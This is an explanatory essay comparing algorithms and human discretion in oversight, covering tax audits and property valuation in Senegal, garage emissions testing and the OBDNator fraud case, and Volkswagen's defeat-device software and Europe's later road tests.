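Inspectors can have innocent reasons for not starting an audit. In the 2022 results, the firms that inspectors chose reported sales 53 percent higher on average than the firms the algorithm chose, because the score treated low reported sales as a warning sign. Inspectors preferred large firms, where a single error can be worth a lot of tax. Size does not fully explain this, though, because they were less likely to start the algorithm's cases at almost every size of firm. They became more likely to start an audit when Bachas and colleagues gave them the firm's data in a convenient form, which suggests they were partly avoiding work. But large firms can also afford large bribes. Brokers in Toamasina steered their most valuable cargo to corrupt inspectors, so a preference for big cases is compatible with both expertise and capture.

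The expertise explanation has better support in the results for firms on which the score lacked data. Only about 28 percent of taxpayers appeared in any outside records. The 2022 analysis found that the score was more likely than inspectors to lead to detected evasion among firms with such records, but less likely among firms without them. These results were also preliminary, but they are what one would expect if inspectors' knowledge filled gaps in the data.

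The experiment measured only the evasion that inspectors found, so the inspectors whose discretion was at stake also produced the evidence about the algorithm. An inspector who resented the new lists could have searched less thoroughly. The results therefore show how the score performed when these inspectors did the audits, which matters to a tax office, but not how much tax the firms on the two lists were evading.

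### What the corruption survey could detect

To measure corruption, the researchers surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited, between October 2020 and May 2021. The study's registration listed reports of bribes, gifts and attempted collusion among the outcomes, and the researchers planned to link each firm's answers to the method that had selected it for audit.

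It is unsurprising that the algorithm made no difference, because it didn't change who carried out the audits. An inspector can offer to overlook a violation for a bribe regardless of how the firm was selected. The algorithm could have prevented firms from paying to stay off the audit list, but a survey made up mostly of audited firms would miss many of those bribes. The survey is therefore better evidence about bribery during audits than about bribery to avoid them. Firms may also have concealed bribes they had paid.

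The score may also have created new opportunities for gaming. The researchers gave inspectors a note explaining its indicators, and a firm that obtained the note could have adjusted its returns to match what customs already knew. Bachas and colleagues cite studies in other countries where firms moved their evasion to items that were harder to check after tax authorities began using new outside records. There is no evidence that this happened in Senegal.

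### Would machine learning have done better?

The researchers also simulated a machine-learning alternative and found that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. In the *README* for their code, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) identify it as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. An earlier random forest, built at the design stage, had predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators.

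The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much tax unaudited firms evade, and a more powerful model would not change that. A model trained on past audits has data only on the firms inspectors chose to visit and the violations they chose to record. If inspectors had protected a firm for years, it might have no record of evasion, and the model could wrongly rate it as compliant. Thorough audits of randomly chosen firms, by people who answer to neither the firms nor the local office, would provide better training data and an independent measure of evasion.

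### Valuing 41,600 properties

Senegal taxes property on its annual market rent, but most rental agreements in Dakar are informal, and the administration had no systematic record of prices. Officials went from house to house, asked occupants about rent and used their own judgement when the answers were missing or implausible. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested two alternatives during the city's first digital property census, mostly between June 2021 and April 2023.

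The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In 47 neighbourhoods, officials set the property values. In the other 47, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and the state of the fence, into a tablet. An algorithm (the field version) then computed a value that the tablet did not show them. The researchers later applied a second algorithm (the remote version) to the same 47 neighbourhoods without using the officials' entries.

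For a benchmark, the researchers hired licensed assessors, whose daily fee was ten times that of the field officials, to value a representative sample of 4,916 properties. They also used these values to fit the algorithms, with the equation

ln V = α + β ln A + γF + Σₖ θₖXₖ + s

where V is annual rental value, A is built area, F is the number of floors, the Xₖ are the features visible from the street, and s is an adjustment for the neighbourhood. The remote version leaves out the Xₖ. Satellite images supplied the ground area, though the remote version still took the number of floors from the assessors. The main results held when the researchers left out building height.

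The field version reduced the average absolute error by 45 percent compared with officials' judgement, and the remote version reduced it by 56 percent. The gains in fairness were just as large. The table gives the median tax bill as a share of a property's market rent, and the average spread of that share around its median.

| | Officials' judgement | Field version | Remote version | Tax code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
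| Cheapest fifth of properties | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread around the median | 143% | 60% | 46% | |

When officials valued properties by judgement, owners of the most expensive properties faced a lower tax rate than owners of the cheapest, although the law is meant to do the opposite. An owner's bill also depended heavily on which official valued the property. Differences between officials explained 34 percent of the variation in errors when they set the values, and 9 percent under the field version.

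The remote version was better than the field version because the officials often entered the features incorrectly. Otherwise, it should have been slightly worse, because it used less information. The field version's average error in annual rent was 1.94 million CFA francs (roughly $3,500) larger per property with the officials' entries than with the assessors'.

Since the assessors supplied both the training data and the benchmark, the algorithms might have looked accurate merely by copying the assessors' habits. The researchers got almost the same results for properties they had not used to fit the algorithms. They also refitted the algorithms to values from surveys of owners and tenants. These weaker versions still came closer to the benchmark than the officials did, although only the improvement in median error was statistically significant.

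### Ignorance rather than bribes

Knebelmann and colleagues tested whether bribery explained the low values given to expensive houses. They showed 166 officials photographs of one cheap and one expensive property, named the neighbourhoods and asked for the monthly rent. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet the average estimate for the expensive property was 31 percent of its true value. The resulting tax rate would have been 1.8 percent, almost the same as the 1.7 percent in the census.

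If officials and owners were colluding, valuations should also be lower where the two had met. Among the most expensive fifth of properties, the median valuation was 31 percent of market value when they had met and 20 percent when they hadn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 1 percent of owners in a later survey said anyone had asked them for a bribe. Each test has a weakness. The photographs covered only two properties, officials themselves recorded whether they had met the owner, and people may lie about bribes. Together, the tests still make it unlikely that collusion caused most of the undervaluation.

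The officials probably knew little about expensive housing. Those who were tenants paid, on average, rents in the bottom 5 percent of market values. Neither a fact sheet about Dakar property values nor field experience made their estimates more accurate. Some of their errors came from sympathy. They valued the property in the same photograph 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, and 42 percent disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax.

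Algorithms may still be useful against bribery elsewhere. The officials in Senegal were temporary staff who collected no money, and a separate agency delivered the bills. Knebelmann and colleagues contrast their survey with one in Punjab, Pakistan, where 76 percent of households thought tax collectors solicited bribes. In such a place, an algorithm that sets property values might remove collusion as well as ignorance.

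Discretion had an advantage for the cheapest fifth of properties. Officials' median valuation there was 83 percent of market value, while both algorithms overshot by more than 20 percent. The researchers suggest keeping officials for this group if the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poorer owners. The government could also let an individual inspection override the formula, as Spain's Supreme Court did in 2020, but an owner could then try to bribe the inspector.

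### Why the verdicts differ

The property algorithms learned from professional valuations, and built area and location, which an owner can't easily change, explained most of the differences in value. The audit score had to detect what firms were deliberately hiding, partly from figures the same firms had supplied. It was also compared with career tax inspectors, whereas most of the property officials were new to the administration and had received four days of training.

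The other major difference was whether officials could disregard the algorithm's output. In the neighbourhoods assigned to the algorithm, tax bills used the remote version's values, which did not depend on anything the officials had entered. The audit score produced a list of firms that inspectors could ignore. Their discretion had moved from choosing the firms to deciding which files to open and how closely to examine them.

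All these differences were present at once, so the two experiments can't show which mattered most. Managers' knowledge of their staff may also matter, along with inspectors' knowledge of firms. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency finished about 35 percent of their cases on time when an algorithm assigned the cases, compared with 40 percent when managers did. The difference is only weakly significant, but the paper attributes it to managers' practice of giving complex cases to experienced analysts.

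Even in Dakar, people still had to collect the tax. The remote version raised the total amount assessed by 68 percent, but payments rose by only 15 percent, and about three-quarters of owners paid nothing.

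## Garage emissions checks, from tailpipe tests to plug-in readers

Unlike tax officials, who work for the government, the inspectors in most American emissions programmes are private garages that drivers choose and pay. Of the 29 states that test cars, 21 leave the work to licensed private businesses, according to a survey in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026). The bureau regulates more than 8,000 such stations in California. Garages have commercial reasons to pass cars that should fail, so regulators have automated the measurement with readers that collect data from the car's own computer. The mechanic still decides what to plug the reader into.

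### Garages that want customers back

New York State fixes the price of an emissions test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages earned far more from service and repairs, which cost over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example. They typically kept half of such bills as gross margin. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so honestly failing a car could cost a garage much more than the test fee.

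Lenient emissions testing is a form of capture that doesn't require bribes. Mechanics earn hourly wages, undercover operations have seldom found them taking money, and those who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage, which suggests that leniency is mainly the firm's policy. With a tailpipe test, a mechanic could pass a failing car by temporarily adjusting the engine or by sampling the exhaust of a cleaner car, which regulators call clean piping. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages had fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

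Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. All were plug-in tests, so any leniency the study found had persisted despite automation. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after they controlled for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so even the smaller figure means that, for each additional rival, one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed.

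The pattern could also arise if people who live near clusters of garages drive cleaner cars. But pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at the 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Pass rates also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages, which needed customers and could not attract them with a lower price, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

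New York's rules allowed another check. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which finish only after some driving. The state let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two unfinished self-checks and newer cars with only one, so erasing codes worked better on the older group. Each nearby rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. Age may explain part of the difference, because older cars fail more often and give a lenient garage more to overlook. Taken together, though, the comparisons make it unlikely that cleaner cars are the main explanation.

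### When a monopoly ends

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile than the earlier figure of less than a tenth of a point per rival. Chile's transport ministry decides by public tender how many firms may test cars in each local market and what they may charge. About half of the more than 50 markets in the study had a single firm. In 13 markets, the ministry held tenders specifically to add competitors.

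The estimate is based on over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, tracked by licence plate. It measures how results changed for the same vehicle and within the same firm around the time a competitor arrived. When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing the combined smog and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the smog check alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the established firm rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

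The comparison follows the same cars as they age, so a different mix of cars can't explain this. But pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues think firms were building a reputation for easy passes, since they knew about the new entrant a year ahead. The early rise could also mean that something else in these markets was changing. State air monitors recorded about 20 percent more pollution after a competitor arrived, which suggests there were dirtier cars on the road. Some of that increase may have come from additional traffic, though, because the ministry mostly added firms where the number of vehicles had grown.

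The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and later entrants added little, which may reconcile the two studies. Nearly half of New York's garages had no rival within 0.2 miles, but many of their customers could have driven a little further to find one. If most garages in a market are already lenient, one more competitor has almost no effect. Barahona and colleagues also found virtually no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, although other evidence indicates that stations there manipulate tests.

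Their model explains why two firms might fail to stay honest even though both would earn more that way. Let p be the profit on a test before any penalty, c the expected penalty per test for a station that cheats, and s the share of drivers (more than half) that a cheating station attracts from an honest rival. The two conditions below are a rearrangement of theirs. Cheating pays against an honest rival if

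(p − c)s > p/2

and against a cheating rival if

(p − c)/2 > p(1 − s)

If p is $20 and s is 70 percent, the first condition holds when c is below $5.71 and the second when c is below $8. An expected penalty of $7 is therefore enough to deter two honest stations from starting to cheat, but too low to give two cheating stations a reason to stop. A regulator needs heavier enforcement to end cheating in a market than to prevent it.

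A monopolist gains no customers by cheating, so Barahona and colleagues recommend that governments have firms compete for a contract to be the only operator in each market, as some jurisdictions in Europe do. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station, much as customs in Madagascar assigned importers' declarations to inspectors. The researchers concede that neither arrangement would stop a mechanic from taking a bribe without the station owner's knowledge.

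### What the reader takes away from the mechanic

The plug-in test uses the on-board diagnostic system, a computer that monitors the engine and emissions controls and stores a code when it detects a fault. Since 2004, New York has used the test for cars from 1996 onwards. California moved most of its testing to a plug-in system in March 2015. *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Thong Cong Truong* (2025), a licensing decision from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, describes the procedure.

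The technician first identifies himself to the state's system, which has used hand scans for this since May 2023. He scans the car's identification number, checks that the engine warning light works, and looks over the emissions parts. He then plugs a certified reader into the car's diagnostic port. The reader takes one or two minutes to retrieve the data, which the system sends to a state database. Software applies fixed rules, with no machine learning, to determine whether the car passes. If it does, the software sends a certificate to the motor vehicle department.

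With a plug-in reader, the mechanic can't misplace a probe, type in a false number or interpret a borderline result. He still has discretion over the visual inspection and, above all, over what he plugs the reader into. The test now records whether the car's computer has detected a fault instead of measuring pollution, so an inspector who trusts the result has to trust that computer as well.

Automation also made some cheating easier to catch. Investigators of tailpipe fraud had to send in undercover cars or watch a garage. By 2011 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was telling inspectors that the new tests could reveal when the data didn't match the car entered in the system. It cited a garage near Atlanta where three inspectors had issued more than 1,400 false certificates in five months by plugging the reader into cars they knew would pass. They charged $100 to $125 each,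 when a legitimate test usually cost $20. Finding a clean car of the right make and model for every customer is laborious, however. In another of the agency's cases, technicians in North Carolina had bought an illegal simulator online.

### The OBDNator

In April 2024 federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of twelve people over a much more capable simulator. According to *12 Members of Smog Inspection Cheating Ring Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California), the defendants, many of them smog station owners, allegedly conspired from October 2015 to March 2024 to cheat California's test with a device named the OBDNator. One defendant is accused of designing the device and selling it for as much as $18,000.

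According to prosecutors, the technician plugged the state's reader into the OBDNator instead of the car. The device supplied the identification number of the customer's car and passing test data in the format expected for its make, model and year. Users kept collections of data from clean cars for this purpose. With the latest version, they could pass a car that wasn't at the station. Some defendants also taught classes on the device and used chat groups to discuss how to avoid detection.

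The scheme allegedly began only seven months after California introduced its new system. At the premium the Atlanta inspectors had charged, a station would recover the $18,000 it spent on the device after roughly 170 to 225 false certificates, and each further one would cost almost nothing to produce. The buyers did not have to corrupt anyone at the state agency or break into its database.

The charges remain allegations, and neither prosecutors nor the press appear to have announced a plea, verdict or dismissal. The number of cars involved is unknown. Prosecutors said the state had detected a cheating device of some kind in more than 0.5 percent of tests over about six months before the indictment. At 2024 and 2025 testing volumes, that would be around 24,000 tests. Prosecutors believed the true number was higher, because a skilled user with up-to-date software could sometimes avoid detection.

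### What the roadside checks can prove

California also tests cars at the roadside, where neither the garages nor the drivers control the reading. Highway patrol officers pick cars at random and direct them to a site where staff of the Bureau of Automotive Repair run a shortened version of the station test. The result doesn't affect the car's official status, so the driver has nothing to gain by cheating. In 2023, 13.5 percent of cars failed at the roadside, compared with 7 percent at the stations.

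Prosecutors cited this difference as an indication of how undetected cheating puts polluting cars on the road. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Federal Prosecutors Indict Participants in Smog Check Inspection Scheme* (2024) gave the same figures but said it was unclear how many vehicles the scheme had affected. The difference shows that the stations' results understate the share of faulty cars on the road, but not how many of those cars passed by fraud or how many of the fraudulent passes involved an OBDNator.

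Drivers often have a car repaired shortly before its official test, which lowers the failure rate at stations without cheating. In its 2026 report, the Bureau of Automotive Repair estimates that such repairs account for 3 points of the gap, or 580,000 cars over two years. It attributes another 2 points to differences in mileage, region and unfinished self-checks. A car can also pass honestly and develop a fault months later. The bureau has not yet subtracted anything for this, but plans to analyse it for its 2028 report.

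Other flaws in the comparison could hide fraud. Close to 40 percent of drivers declined the roadside test in 2024 and 2025, and some of them may have known their cars would fail. The bureau thinks these refusals do not skew the results much, because the refusers' past smog checks looked similar to the participants'. But those records come from the stations whose honesty is in doubt. Roadside staff also skip some visual checks, so they miss a few cars that a thorough station would fail.

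The latest rates, for 2024 and 2025, are about 14 percent at the roadside and 7 percent at stations, a gap of 7 points. After deductions of 3 and 2 points, the bureau concludes that fraud is limited to about 5 percent. That result requires a starting gap of 10 points, a figure that an outside reviewer used and the bureau did not correct. The same deductions from a 7-point gap would leave 2 percent. On 19 million tests, the difference between the two estimates is more than half a million cars.

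The gap also widens as cars age. About 4 percent of eight-year-old cars failed at stations and 5 percent at the roadside, compared with 15 and 34 percent of 25-year-old cars. Owners of old cars have the most to gain from a false pass, but old cars also break down more often between tests, so the pattern fits both explanations.

The roadside check is independent of the garage, but it still relies on the car's computer. It can expose a station that tested a simulator instead of the car, because the roadside reader is plugged into the real car. But it can miss a car whose computer someone has reprogrammed to ignore faults. Measuring pollution independently of the computer would require sampling the exhaust.

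### Finding cheats in the data

The state also searches the test data for signs of fraud. At the end of some tests, chosen at random, the system prompts the technician to raise the engine speed. The result doesn't affect whether the car passes and is used only to catch simulators. When a real petrol engine speeds up, the throttle opens, more air flows in and the intake pressure changes, but a crude simulator may change only the engine speed.

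In the San Jose licensing case, a bureau specialist identified more than 200 tests with suspicious data and examined 14 closely. In each, engine speed more than doubled while the throttle, airflow and pressure readings did not change. He concluded that no petrol engine could have produced such data, based on his experience as a mechanic, his work with smog-check data and his measurements of five cars. Five cars is a small sample, but the physical reasoning is sound. A simulator that also varied the other readings would be harder to catch.

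Detection had not led quickly to punishment there. Bureau staff who visited the station in October 2020 reported finding electronic devices connected to the test equipment and handwritten instructions for fraudulent tests. They counselled a technician and returned a laptop two months later. In November 2021 they reported finding more equipment for simulating cars, which they again returned after counselling. The 14 tests took place later, between November 2022 and February 2023.

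The bureau gives each station a score, the follow-up pass rate, which measures whether cars the station certified earlier are passing their current test more often than expected. If a station passes cars with faults, many of them should fail next time, and its score should drop. In 2024 and 2025, cars from stations scoring at least 0.9 failed roadside tests less often than cars from low-scoring stations. Part of the difference may be due to the customers, since drivers who expect to fail have reason to seek out lenient stations. The score can also miss a dishonest station if its customers go to another dishonest station for their next test.

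The bureau rewards good performance by directing some of the cars most likely to fail to stations in its STAR programme. These stations carried out 83 percent of all tests in 2025. Their average follow-up score was 0.479, compared with 0.477 at other stations. The bureau cites this difference as evidence that STAR stations do better, but it is too small to matter to a driver or a regulator.

Many stations and technicians have nevertheless lost their licences because of statistical evidence. From 2016 to 2025 the bureau filed 1,534 cases based on test data alone, without undercover cars or surveillance. These have led to 1,356 revocations so far. Filings fell from a peak of 555 in 2017 to 115 in 2025. The bureau warns that this decline does not necessarily mean less fraud, because cases have become more complex and there are fewer stations.

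More encouragingly, the roadside failure rate fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2025, while the rate at stations barely changed. Data-based enforcement may have contributed, since most of the revocations came early in that period, but the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from other changes, such as longer-lasting repairs.

### Lighter consequences for the same reading

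Penalties for tampering depend on officials who never use the plug-in reader. On 21 January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostic devices in vehicles. The trade press article *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes* (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026) also cites a CBS News report that the deputy attorney general told prosecutors in a memo to drop pending cases.

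Most of these cases involved diesel trucks and pickups. Their owners remove a filter or another part that costs money to maintain, and a mechanic then reprograms the diagnostic computer so that it doesn't detect the missing part. Federal prosecutors had pursued such cases more actively after the discovery that Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. In one case, a diesel repair business disabled the diagnostics on at least 344 heavy trucks. Its owner pleaded guilty in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

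The department said it made the change to follow sound enforcement principles, use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization" in environmental law. It said it would still bring civil cases when appropriate. Republican lawmakers had long complained that the prosecutions punished small businesses and tradespeople instead of large polluters.

The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the act. According to Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Emissions Tampering* (2025), a defendant in a federal appeal argued that this doesn't cover diagnostic systems, because the act requires manufacturers to install them but doesn't require anyone to maintain them. A district court had rejected this reading. The law firm found the government's position questionable, and CBS reports that the Justice Department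 has now adopted much the same argument as the defendant.

Critics dispute both the legal interpretation and the likely effect. According to Roberts and Lockridge, EPA lawyers warned internally that the act does require owners to maintain emissions software, and that weaker criminal enforcement could undermine compliance. Environmental advocates cite the agency's estimate that owners removed emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel trucks over a decade, releasing hundreds of thousands of tons of extra nitrogen oxides.

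The decision lowers the penalty without changing the chance of detection, so more deals between truck owners and mechanics become worthwhile. The size of the increase depends on civil enforcement. Fines can still reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle, and states such as California still pursue tampering on their own. The department announced the change openly and gave its reasons, and the public record doesn't establish that it was a case of capture.

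Van Ness Feldman's *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance*, another law firm's analysis, leaves open whether the policy rules out all criminal cases over aftermarket parts or only some. The policy did not necessarily end the OBDNator case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2024) lists the charges in that case as conspiracy and a violation of the act's clause on false statements, which is separate from the clause on tampering. The OBDNator's alleged users did not alter the customer's diagnostic computer but sent the state another car's data.

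## Volkswagen's software that recognised the test

A regulator has to approve a car model before it can be sold. For approval, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse the exhaust. The driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds and accelerations so that regulators can compare models. The European Union's old sequence, the New European Driving Cycle, covered 11 kilometres in 20 minutes, with temperature and humidity held within set limits. Regulators publish these sequences, so carmakers know in advance what their cars will have to do.

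In the United States, a manufacturer sends the test results to the EPA with a description of every device that adjusts the emissions controls according to speed, temperature or similar conditions. Some of these devices are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage. Broadly, a device is a defeat device under US law if it weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification.

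From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with undeclared defeat devices. The figure comes from the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true in January 2017. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives about 590,000. Volkswagen has said that 11 million of its cars worldwide had such a device.

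### Two modes in one engine

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software with two modes. The car met the limits in "dyno mode", named after the dynamometer (the laboratory's rollers), but its emissions controls did much less in "street mode". In Audi's larger engines, the software reduced the use of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller tank, more boot space and longer intervals between services.

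The software detected from ordinary sensor readings that a test was under way. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of inputs, which includes the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the car's speed follows a published sequence and nobody turns the steering wheel, a combination the software could recognise without machine learning.

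The software could still mistake a test for ordinary driving, in which case the car would fail the test. It could also mistake ordinary driving for a test and run the emissions system at full strength for longer than its designers had intended. Volkswagen's engineers suspected this second error in 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars. They changed the software so that the car started in street mode and switched only when it detected a test, and they added the steering angle as a signal to make detection more reliable. The company also installed the new version in older cars, through an update it described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

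Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Some objected again to the steering feature. The scheme depended on the silence of many employees, and of people at a half-owned engineering company in Berlin who helped to create the software, but it required no help from testers or regulators. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, so Volkswagen had no reason to bribe the people who read them. Volkswagen gamed the test without capturing its overseers, and one piece of software was enough to do this in hundreds of thousands of cars.

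### Three diesels on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports results for three cars. The researchers fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it on five routes, including motorways, city centres and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

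| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the US limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

The study does not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens. US government documents put emissions at up to about 40 times the limit, slightly above the study's maximum.

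A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating, and car C's tenfold excess in the hills shows how much the route can matter. But cars A and B were far above the limit on every type of route, even though the researchers started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than the cold start in the laboratory test. Instrument error couldn't explain the gap either. When European regulators later set limits for road tests, they allowed a 43 percent margin for the lower accuracy of portable equipment, whereas car A emitted at least fifteen times the limit. None of the cars had a stored fault code, so they would probably all have passed a garage check with a plug-in reader.

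Cars A and B met the limit in a state laboratory that Volkswagen had not hired, so more honest testers would have made no difference. An independent measurement, taken under conditions the software did not recognise as a test, exposed the gap.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

The study found a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. For more than a year, the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs that left the real cause hidden. CARB ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions.

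The regulators had leverage because they controlled future sales, and they threatened not to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015 that would have continued the concealment, but an employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

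The cheating software in the larger engines went undetected for longer. In March 2015 Audi employees assured CARB that these engines didn't have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models about a day later. In November Audi admitted that the larger engines also had a defeat device.

Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties in the United States came to $4.3 billion, or more than $7,000 per car, in addition to about $11 billion for owners and environmental repair. The penalty per car for the same software appears to have been far smaller in Europe, though the comparison is rough. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) notes that no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules themselves. The fines it lists under other laws total about €1.8 billion, or roughly €220 for each car the group had recalled in the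 EU.

### Testers whom the carmakers chose

Human oversight in Europe's approval system was also weak. National authorities approve new models, but accredited bodies called technical services carry out the tests. According to the European Court of Auditors, a European Parliament inquiry after the scandal found that carmakers could choose their technical service. Fees were a significant source of revenue for both the technical services and the authorities, and most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. A carmaker could rehearse as often as it liked before inviting the technical service to the final test. The inquiry also found that the authorities and technical services made only the minimum checks the law required.

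Technical services had a commercial reason to accommodate carmakers, because they wanted repeat business. This doesn't establish that any of them falsified a reading, and they seldom needed to, because the rules gave carmakers so much leeway. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes cars that arrived for testing with taped seams, side mirrors removed and over-inflated tyres, all of which lowered the official fuel consumption.

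To measure the effect, Reynaert and Sallee used 24 million fuel purchases by some 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. Drivers entered their odometer reading at the pump, so the researchers could calculate how much fuel each car used on the road. They defined the gap as

D = (r − l)/l

where r is fuel use on the road and l is the official laboratory figure. The gap was about 12 percent for the oldest cars in the data, from 1998, and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the official improvement since the introduction of carbon rules was false.

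The timing supports the researchers' conclusion that carmakers were gaming the test. The gap was fairly stable until the EU announced limits on carbon emissions in 2007 and several countries began to tax cars by their official ratings. Employees whose company pays for fuel may drive less economically, but that would explain a large gap better than a growing one. The increase also persisted when the researchers compared different versions of the same model and controlled for the season and the distance driven. But they could not distinguish tricks the rules permitted from engines tuned to the test.

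The fuel gap increased for every major make and was largest for Renault, Toyota and Ford, so it was an industry-wide problem, separate from Volkswagen's NOx software. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that car buyers benefited on balance, because gaming made it cheaper for carmakers to comply and part of the saving reached buyers through lower prices. If so, buyers had less reason to object than everyone else affected by the emissions.

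American manufacturers run the approval tests themselves, without a technical service to watch them. The EPA repeats about 15 percent of the tests, some chosen at random and others by risk. Repeating a test can catch a false report, but it couldn't catch Volkswagen's software, which responded the same way to both tests.

### Europe takes the test outside

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre investigated road testing as early as 2007 and reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, several governments retested diesels from many manufacturers and found that almost all the recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that most carmakers used defeat devices and that the approval authorities had not checked for them.

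The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts* gives an estimate of 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 from diesel NOx above the legal limits. The estimate covers trucks as well as cars, and excess emissions from every cause, so Volkswagen's software accounts for only some of those deaths.

In September 2017 the EU added a road test to the laboratory one. A car carries portable instruments through traffic in a city, in the country and on a motorway. Its average NOx emissions must stay below a limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. The Commission first proposed a temporary limit of 128 milligrams per kilometre for diesels, but the final rules allowed 168, compared with 80 in the laboratory. Some researchers argue that the legislative process weakened the test. The limit for all new diesel cars fell to about 114 milligrams in 2021.

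The road test improved the cars as well as their results. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the limit of 168 milligrams. Diesels approved under the two previous standards had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. The European Court of Auditors attributes most of the improvement to better exhaust treatment. Diesels could not have passed without it, so carmakers had to install equipment that worked on the road under the conditions the test covers. Passing doesn't prove that a car stays below the limit at other times.

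More recent official tests support this. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that no car failed the standard laboratory or road tests for exhaust emissions in 2023, although one failed a durability test. But some cars had high emissions under more demanding conditions. One diesel emitted relatively high levels of NOx at high altitude because its software switched off exhaust gas recirculation. Some petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy engine loads, when the software added extra fuel, reportedly to protect the engine.

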